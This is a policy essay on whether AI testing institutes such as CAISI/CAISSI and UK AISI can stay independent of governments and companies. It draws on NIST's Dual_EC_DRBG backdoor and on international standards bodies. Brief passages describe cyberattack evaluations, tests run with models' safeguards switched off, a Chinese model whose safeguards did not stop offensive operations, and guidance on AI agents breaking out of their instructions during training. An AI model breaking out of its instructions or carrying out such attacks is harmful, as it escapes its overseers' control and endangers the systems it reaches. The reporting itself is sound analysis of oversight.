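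Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would put the centre into law and override many state AI laws. The draft could give the centre a firmer legal basis but, depending on which state laws it covers, remove some of the provisions that give NIST's AI guidance its force. In November, after a dismissal and a resignation, the centre had no permanent director. Even if Congress passes the House bill as the committee received it, the law will expire after five years.

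## Can a government testing institute be independent of ministers and of the companies it tests?

Because NIST's advice is voluntary, its influence depends on people trusting that the advice is honest and technically sound. For most of its history, that was easy to believe. NIST doesn't sell products that compete with the ones it measures, and it usually publishes its reasoning. When it wanted a new encryption standard in 1997, it held an open competition, let cryptographers around the world try to break the entries, and chose a design by two Belgians. That design became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which foreign governments and companies use without much worry that Washington can read their messages.

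The case that damaged this reputation was also about encryption.

### The random number generator

Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of producing them. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST developed with the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and intercepts other people's. It was much slower than the other three and relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The standard didn't explain how these points were chosen.

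In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, showed that whoever chose the points P and Q could have a way to predict the generator's output. The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it multiplies Q by s and releases most of one coordinate of the result as its "random" output, then multiplies P by s to get the next secret number. If the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can reconstruct sQ from the output, with a little trial and error for the missing digits, and multiply it by d to get sP. That reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. Nobody else can feasibly work out d from P and Q, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had it.

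NIST left the method in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into commercial encryption, and the *New York Times* pointed to this standard. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it removed the generator from a draft revision of the standard. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew d. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, found unauthorised changes in its software, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced Q with a different point, making a weakness that may have been meant for American spies useful to somebody else.

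NIST's outside advisory board convened a panel of experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and reported in July 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise and had too few cryptographers of its own. The board accepted that NIST would keep consulting the NSA, as federal law requires, but said NIST must be able to assess the agency's advice and reject it. In 2016 NIST adopted new rules for its cryptographic work, with more openness about how it reaches decisions. That year it also opened a competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. An open competition allows outsiders to find flaws in the candidates, and in 2022 an outside researcher broke one of the finalists over a weekend with a laptop.

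NIST lost its independence by depending on a partner that knew more and had its own interests. As far as anyone knows, no minister ordered it to adopt a bad standard. An AI safety institute could easily come to depend on an intelligence agency, or on the companies it tests, in the same way. Shumow and Ferguson were able to find the problem in NIST's standard because they could read it, but outsiders can't check an AI evaluation that is never published.

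### From safety institute to CAISSI

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. CAISI would still run unclassified tests for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it now also had to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

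The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing, CIO Dive reported. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed spreading AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas. When the centre became CAISSI in the autumn, its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, kept the same list of tasks and replaced "AI" with "SI". A body can promote an industry and also test its products, but readers of its test results will reasonably wonder which job took priority.

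The political interventions in 2026 were more direct. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was gone after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, partly out of dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House acted once it realised Burns had worked at Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and said Commerce had decided to move in a different direction. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in the first Trump administration.

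In early May, Fall announced new testing agreements with companies and praised "independent, rigorous measurement science", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, Transformer reported, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. The testing continued, so the removal may have had little practical effect, but it made the terms harder for outsiders to check.

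The pause in publishing was more serious. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack abilities. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a week later that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the *Journal*'s story, links the instruction to growing fears that people would misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government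 effort".

The centre kept publishing some research during the pause, despite the claim that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's publications has several later entries. In July CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable downloadable model at the time of its release. Reports followed on Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, and on GLM-5.3. All three models are Chinese, and the list includes no assessment of an American model in that period. It is hard to say how much of a change this was, since the centre's best-known reports before the pause, on DeepSeek's models, were also about Chinese products. But a government tester that publishes only the weaknesses of its country's rivals will look like an advocate, even if all its results are accurate.

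Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the NSA's role in AI security, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers. He also noted that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish such findings "as appropriate".

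### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June the government also showed that it could keep a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to require a licence for distributing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Fable 5 was the version for general release and had stronger safeguards. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

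CAISI had only a small part in this. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on its capabilities. But the outcome came from a struggle among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

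The lack of technical influence may have contributed to the White House's first condition for releasing the models again. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that officials at first required Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. Anyone at the centre who had spent time trying to break safeguards could presumably have warned against this condition. According to the roundup, Commerce restored Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

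In this case, politicians seem to have left the tester's conclusions alone and decided on other grounds, whereas the usual worry about independence is that they will change the conclusions. They could do the same even if the law fully protected the institute's independence.

### Moving toward the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out, but a Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by November.

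In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays The Information, a White House official said coordination with Commerce had gone badly, so the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. A Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage it when he helped to pause its reports.

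On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House arrangement was informal, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. The details are therefore uncertain, though they fit the October report. In the version ABC News carried, critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed a test result.

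Some technical work has continued in public. In October the centre worked with two security agencies on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which names the NSA on its cover, unlike in 2006. It lists ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their instructions during training or testing, and the tenth is to share information publicly. NIST is also taking comments on the centre's uplift draft until 22 February 2027.

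### The case for political control

Much of what the White House did can reasonably be defended. A tester can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but whether to give that model to 100 companies, so that they can fix their software before attackers find the same flaws, depends on how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Voters can remove a president who gets this wrong but not the head of a testing centre, and they might not want that person to be a recent employee of one of the companies affected.

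National security requires keeping some details of dangerous results secret. It is also understandable for a government to want one coordinated policy when the Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence agencies are all involved.

These arguments justify political control over how to respond to a test result, but not much control over the result itself or over whether the public learns that a test took place. To judge how ministers handled a dangerous model, voters need some idea of what the ministers knew. A group of senators asked for something close to this in August. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls for public standards on when the government may limit access to a model, while leaving the government free to act quickly on real risks. The senators also accept that part of the administration's answer might be classified.

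The Dual_EC_DRBG case suggests that governments should be careful about which agency they put in charge. The NSA wants American software to be secure, but it also wants ways into other people's software. AI models that find software flaws serve both purposes. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the NSA was using an early version of Mythos in April, and the June order made the NSA a judge of which models count as dangerous. The agency is well qualified to judge this, but someone without an interest in using the models should be able to check its judgments.

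### Britain's institute has influence without legal independence

UK AISI has no stronger formal protection than CAISI. It is part of a government department and can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Ministers also redirected it in February 2025, when they renamed it and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The British institute is much better resourced than the American centre, however. The Associated Press reported an eightfold difference in funding, counting only the money that Congress provided to the American centre. Transformer also counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the American centre's funding to about $15 million this year. It puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that, with more than three times as many staff. By either account, Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million.

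The companies' own documents suggest that the funding has produced results. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card" that describes the model and how it was tested. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, the American centre. The comparison is imperfect because the companies write the cards and CAISI may have reported problems in confidence. But these factors probably don't explain the whole difference, since both institutes work under voluntary arrangements with the same companies.

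UK AISI is also close to people in power. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the institute got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These ties give British officials reasons to listen to the institute, and its staff may learn about threats that companies can't see. But working closely with an intelligence agency also exposes the institute to the same risk that NIST ran with the NSA.

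UK AISI has still published results in its own name, including a comparison of the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. British ministers may tolerate this more easily because they have less at stake when an American or Chinese company looks bad. The arrangement works because successive ministers have funded the institute and mostly not interfered with its results, but a future minister could withdraw the funding or start interfering.

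### What consent buys

The American institute's testing agreements have all been voluntary, so a company that dislikes how the institute behaves can decline the next test. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two agreements, and later ones were with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

A developer's consent does give testers access that they couldn't get through an ordinary paid account, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows. The testers used the leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which only the developers could arrange, so that the models would refuse less and show their full abilities. Moonshot had not yet made Kimi K3 available to download, so the testers had to work around the way it was hosted and could run only some of their tests. Their overall estimate of its cyberattack ability rested on a single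 benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for the other models.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an exercise in which models attacked a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17, though it completed the whole chain in one of its ten attempts. The paper also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. UK AISI and CAISI needed the American companies' help to make the comparison, but they did not need Moonshot's permission to publish their criticism of its safeguards.

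Voluntary access lets testers examine a model more closely, but it also lets the company veto the test. Depending on the agreement, the company may also have a say over timing and publication, though it probably can't dictate a finding. Self-restraint by the institute is harder to detect. Its staff know that they will need the same company's next model in a few months. They may soften a sentence or skip an awkward test without anyone asking them to, and an outsider would have to see the drafts to know.

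In the most visible American dispute, though, White House officials, not the companies, stopped publication, a week after OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI. Large developers may well prefer a competent technical tester to a struggle among presidential advisers, whose outcome is hard to predict and even harder to contest.

The events of June also made companies' consent to testing less free than it looks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was a warning to the industry of what the administration will do to companies that resist it. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of power. A developer that refuses a test now has to consider that the testers' department can take its model off the market. That should make companies more willing to sign agreements,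 but it may also make them less candid afterwards, because a weakness they admit to the testers could reach the officials who issue the licences.

Institutes also depend on the companies for staff. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the American centre, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, where Leung also worked. Few people outside the leading companies have the skills to test such models, and an institute that refused to hire from those companies would end up relying on their explanations, much as NIST relied on the NSA's. It makes more sense to hire people from the companies, have them give up any shares, and keep them out of decisions about a former employer for a few years. Burns's time at Anthropic was a fair reason to ask for these precautions, but if the reported motive is right, removing him punished him for having worked at that particular company.

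### What a law could protect

The bill that the House science committee approved in June would give the American centre a basis in law. Transformer argues that this would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre and would help the centre recruit. Both claims seem right. But a president could still choose and dismiss the centre's head, and ignore its results.

Fixed terms are the traditional way to protect officials' independence, but they recently failed to protect the board that oversees the US National Science Foundation. Its members serve six-year terms, the American Institute of Physics notes in its policy news. The White House dismissed all of them on a Friday in April 2026 and gave no reason until the following Monday, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). A fixed term protects an appointee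 only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal, and the Supreme Court has now made such limits much harder to rely on.

The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that rule in 1935. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without giving any of those reasons, and the Court sided with him in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) concludes that neutral technical oversight by independent agencies will erode significantly. It also attributes this to the 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling, which ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Loper Bright* matters mainly to regulators, since an institute that only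 tests models has few rules to interpret.

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can no longer create an AI commission on the FTC's pattern, with members whom the president can't dismiss over a disagreement. The Court had signalled in 2025 that it regards the Federal Reserve as a special case, but a new testing agency could hardly claim a similar history. CAISSI's own position is unchanged, because its director never had that kind of protection.

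Congress could still put testers outside the president's control by making them part of Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, works this way, and its head serves a 15-year term. The Constitution doesn't let such an office enforce laws, but an institute without regulatory power wouldn't need to. However, the institute would then depend on Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding. Companies might also be slower to trust a congressional institute with unreleased models.

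The Federation of American Scientists prefers to move testing outside government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Companies would no longer choose who examines them. This deals well with dependence on the companies, but if the clearinghouse is a federal agency, a president could replace the people who assign the auditors.

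### Would it help to leave NIST?

Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license the private organisations that audit AI companies. The companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The narrower House bill calls only for a study of moving the centre. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed putting the centre in the Department of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

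The conflict of interest is real, but each of those departments has one too. The Energy Department has national security expertise, but also a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War was the department in dispute with Anthropic. None of the interventions of 2026 is known to have started at NIST. They came from the White House and the top of the Commerce Department, and a president can give orders to any of these departments. Moving the centre could bring it money and classified knowledge, but would do little for its independence, and it would lose colleagues who have been publishing unwelcome measurements for decades.

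### A duty to publish

A legal duty to publish looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on who runs the centre. Economic statistics offer a precedent. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, hours after a weak jobs report. The bureau kept producing jobs reports, which it releases on dates it announces in advance. People would notice a missing report, so suppressing one would be politically damaging.

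AI companies don't release models on a government calendar, but a law could require the centre to publish the basic facts of each test within, say, 60 days of the model's release. Anything dangerous could go into a classified annex for Congress, with a written reason for each omission. The law's wording would matter because under the Action Plan's "as appropriate", or the similar wording in the House bill, officials could repeat the pause of June 2026 without breaking any rule.

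Companies might respond by agreeing to fewer tests. That is a serious drawback as long as access is voluntary, and it would affect the deepest tests, which require safeguards to be switched off. Companies would have less to fear if the centre published a short notice, stating only that a test took place and whether it found a serious problem, instead of a full report. If a developer refused even that, the law could require the centre to publish the refusal.

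## Could international standards committees write the safety rules?

No single government can rename an international standards committee or stop it publishing, as the US and UK governments can with CAISI and UK AISI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, are private associations in Geneva with one national member per country. The American member of ISO, ANSI, is a private non-profit, while China's is a government agency. In 2017 the two associations created a joint committee for AI, JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), and ANSI runs its secretariat.

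The members of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, would have to agree on good safety rules in time for them to matter. Somebody else would then have to make companies follow the rules, because ISO and IEC can't.

### From proposal to publication

A standard goes through several drafts and votes, as ISO explains:

1. **Proposal.** The countries that participate in the committee vote for three months on whether to take on the project. A simple majority must agree, and at least five countries must nominate experts.
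2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text. Its members sit as independent experts and don't represent their countries.
3. **Committee draft.** The participating countries comment and vote until they reach consensus, which means that no important group still opposes the text on a point of substance.
4. **Enquiry.** All ISO members have three months to vote. Two-thirds of the participating countries must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative.
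5. **Final vote.** The members vote yes or no over two months, with the same thresholds, and ISO publishes the result.

SC 42 had 39 participating countries in 2024. If only those countries voted, ten of them could block a draft.

Developing a standard takes up to 36 months by default, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, training slides from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge. A project that goes straight from the proposal to the enquiry can finish in nine months. It can't go much faster, because the votes and translation alone take more than six months.

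The experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. ISO and IEC get their money from members' fees and from selling standards, most of which are behind a paywall. Outside organisations can receive SC 42's documents and comment on them, but cannot vote. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD and the ITU among these organisations.

The intergovernmental alternative is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Governments are its members and provide most of its money. Companies can pay to join and help write its technical recommendations, but only governments decide on recommendations with regulatory consequences. A policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), reports that some large American companies have left the ITU and that critics say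 its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals. The brief describes ISO and IEC as more promising for AI.

ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda, and the members have to show that the market needs each proposed standard. A standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release has far fewer potential customers than a common vocabulary for AI, because most of the people it would protect aren't buying anything.

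### How a trade court gave food standards force

Laws and contracts can make international standards binding, as they do with NIST's documents, but international standards also get authority from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a government that regulates a product to use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If a regulation follows an international standard, the WTO presumes that it doesn't obstruct trade unnecessarily.

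Trade law can give force to voluntary international standards, as a dispute over sardines showed. The UN's food and health agencies set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the 1960s to write voluntary food standards. In 1978 it adopted one for canned sardines that allowed sellers to label related species with names such as "Peruvian sardines". The European Union reserved the word "sardines" for a single species that lives mainly in European waters. Peru complained to the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that the EU should have used the Codex standard as a basis for its rule. The EU objected that Codex had not shown it adopted the standard by consensus, but the judges held that consensus wasn't necessary. The EU changed its rule the following year.

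Beef was a harder case. The EU banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29 to adopt limits within which it considered several of those hormones safe. The United States and Canada challenged the ban under the WTO's separate agreement on food safety, which names Codex as the source of international standards. The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a country may set stricter rules than Codex recommends if a scientific risk assessment justifies them. The EU didn't have one but kept the ban, and the United States imposed punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year.

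So a voluntary standard can have a lot of force if a court treats it as the benchmark and the winner can retaliate. But this force works mainly against countries whose rules are stricter than the standard. Peru could use the Codex standard to challenge a European restriction, but nobody could have used it to make a country with no sardine rules adopt some. Advocates of international AI safety rules mostly worry about countries that regulate too little, and the WTO agreement does almost nothing about those countries.

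AI also fits the agreement badly because the agreement covers goods, and a model that people use over the internet looks more like a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are weaker. Governments can also plead national security. And the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

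SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a "management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

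Commercial auditors, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check that the auditors are competent. The organisation seeking certification chooses which of its products and activities the certificate covers.

Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company had procedures for assessing risk and followed them, but it isn't evidence about how much a particular Claude model would help someone make a pathogen. Two certified companies could test equally dangerous models, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own. Both could keep their certificates, because the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

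The certificate still has some value because it requires a company to keep records and make named people responsible, which helps regulators or courts that later investigate what went wrong. But customers may mistakenly take certification to mean that a product is safe.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union relies on standards more heavily than any other government that regulates AI. Its AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or police investigations, and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission requests these from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members, like ISO's, are national standards bodies. Their joint committee for AI is JTC 21.

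If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. A private committee writes the standard, but the presumption applies only after the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials first review whether the text reflects the law.

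The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, then missed an extended deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. Because of those requirements, JTC 21 couldn't just adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard.

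In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures aimed at having the standards available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and agreed to skip the final vote on any standard that did well in the public enquiry. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they promised to keep the process open, but said that comments on a standard that skipped the vote would not be considered until its next version.

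So far companies can rely on only one harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert. A week later the others were still in development. EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with one article of the Act, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in announcing that it "changes everything". Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard deals with how an organisation works. Guides for companies, such as Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, now discuss the two together, but only EN 18286 brings a presumption of conformity.

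The delay also changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Its stated reasons include the missing standards and national authorities that weren't ready. JTC 21 couldn't postpone the law itself, but legislators have little choice when a law depends on a committee's text and that text is late.

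None of these standards deals specifically with frontier models, which worry safety researchers most. Although this is the most ambitious standards system for AI, its committees have yet to start work on those models. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any standards on them. It points companies to a code of practice instead. Independent experts led the drafting, which involved hundreds of participants and took about ten months. That is much faster than JTC 21, but following the code doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity.

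### Bringing in the safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes giving government testers a part in writing standards. These testers have technical staff, contacts abroad and the standing to bring companies and researchers together, and they don't depend on income from selling standards. The brief compares three possible memberships. The "Seoul group" in the table is the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore.

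| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | What it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul group | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the rest of the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's worldwide membership | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary, ways for systems to work together |

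The Seoul group would give the institutes the most control. A few fairly like-minded governments could agree on rules quickly and revise them often, but China and others might reject rules written by a club of rich countries. Most of the institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

Talks that included China could produce a basic level of safety in the two leading AI countries and build some trust. Incident plans are a sensible place to start because each side benefits if the other handles an accident well. The talks would probably be private and exclude civil society and most countries, and American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies could prevent them.

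SC 42 is the easiest to use because it already exists. An institute couldn't join directly because each country has only one member, but it could advise that member and nominate experts to working groups.

The brief recommends using all three for different kinds of standard, with the institutes keeping them consistent, and suggests that the Seoul group could later submit its texts to SC 42. That submission matters more than the brief acknowledges. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a scheme for dolphin-safe tuna as an international standard, because countries could join the body behind it only by invitation. An AI standard from a closed group would probably not qualify either, for the same reason, until a more open body adopted it.

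Some of the ratings are debatable. SC 42 scores low on expertise because its members are general standards organisations, but working-group experts draft the standards, and many of them know AI very well. A bigger problem is that they often work for the companies that will have to follow the standard. The Seoul group also looks less like-minded than it did in 2024, now that the American institute has orders to secure American dominance of AI standards.

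Critics already complain that the institutes' work overlaps with ISO's, as Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports. Making the institutes a source of evidence for SC 42, rather than a rival, would partly address that complaint.

### Faster texts and the companies behind them

ISO has quicker options than a full standard. It can publish a Technical Specification while a subject is still developing, and a Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority of the committee's participating members. JTC 1, the information technology committee that includes SC 42, also lets approved outside organisations submit a finished text, which goes almost straight to the enquiry vote. A group of safety institutes could use this route.

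A company could also try to influence a committee's vote. In December 2006 Ecma, an industry association, submitted to JTC 1 a specification of about 6,000 pages for Microsoft's Office document format. Several countries joined the committee or upgraded their membership shortly before the vote. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes. Microsoft called the offer one employee's mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled its vote because a participant had voted more than once. The draft failed in 2007, then was revised and passed in 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals. The AI companies of 2026 have at least as much money as Microsoft had then, and more at stake.

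Large companies usually gain influence over standards because they can afford to send people to every meeting over the years it takes to write one. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated in January 2025 that 55 per cent of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. According to a contributor to the AI Standards Hub, until the first drafts went out for public comment, people who wanted a clear picture of the committee's work needed access to its meetings or had to piece together minutes.

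In January 2025, a complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules and the mix of experts, according to a European Ombudsman document. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has since asked the Commission to be more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, describes her request.

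Company experts know things that nobody else knows, and a committee without them would write rules that engineers couldn't use. The better remedy is to pay for other people to attend as well. The EU already funds groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work. One of them, the consumer body ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But consumer groups rarely have people who can judge a test for biological weapons risk, so for frontier models the institutes' own staff would have to do much of this work.

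### One country, one vote, but few countries in the room

ISO gives Luxembourg and India one vote each, which formally puts poorer countries on an equal footing. But a country's vote has little influence unless it can find experts and pay for years of participation. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating countries for its May meeting in São Paulo. Twelve were in western Europe, two were in Africa, and Brazil, the host, was the only one in Latin America. JTC 1's AI subcommittee, SC 42, has a broader membership, including Rwanda and the Philippines.

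The WTO rule makes this imbalance more serious, because a country that had no part in drafting a standard may still have to base its regulations on it. Moving the work to the ITU, where nearly every government is a member, wouldn't necessarily help. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were shaping the ITU's face recognition standards, and that countries in Africa and elsewhere often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. A more practical answer is a trust fund like the one Codex uses to help poorer countries take part effectively in its work. A similar fund for AI would cost little compared with what the industry spends.

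### Standards before the science

A committee can standardise a measurement only after somebody knows how to make it. CAISSI's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft. If SC 42 standardised a method now, companies could spend years passing a test that measured the wrong thing, since ISO usually reviews a standard only every five years. The committee can start a revision earlier, but that also requires votes.

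In its 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST listed terminology, shared testing practices and incident response plans as ready and urgent, but said that methods for interpreting what happens inside a model needed more research first. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* cites this plan, yet offers shared interpretability methods as its example of a standard for SC 42's worldwide membership. SC 42, the slowest group, would then be working on one of the least settled subjects.

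The usual reply is to standardise processes first. A committee can require a company to test a model before release, keep the results, let outsiders check them and have a plan for accidents, without deciding which test is best. Such rules go out of date slowly and would give testers better records to work with. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and more research won't settle that. The AI Act leaves part of that decision to others by requiring that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "acceptable" without giving a number.

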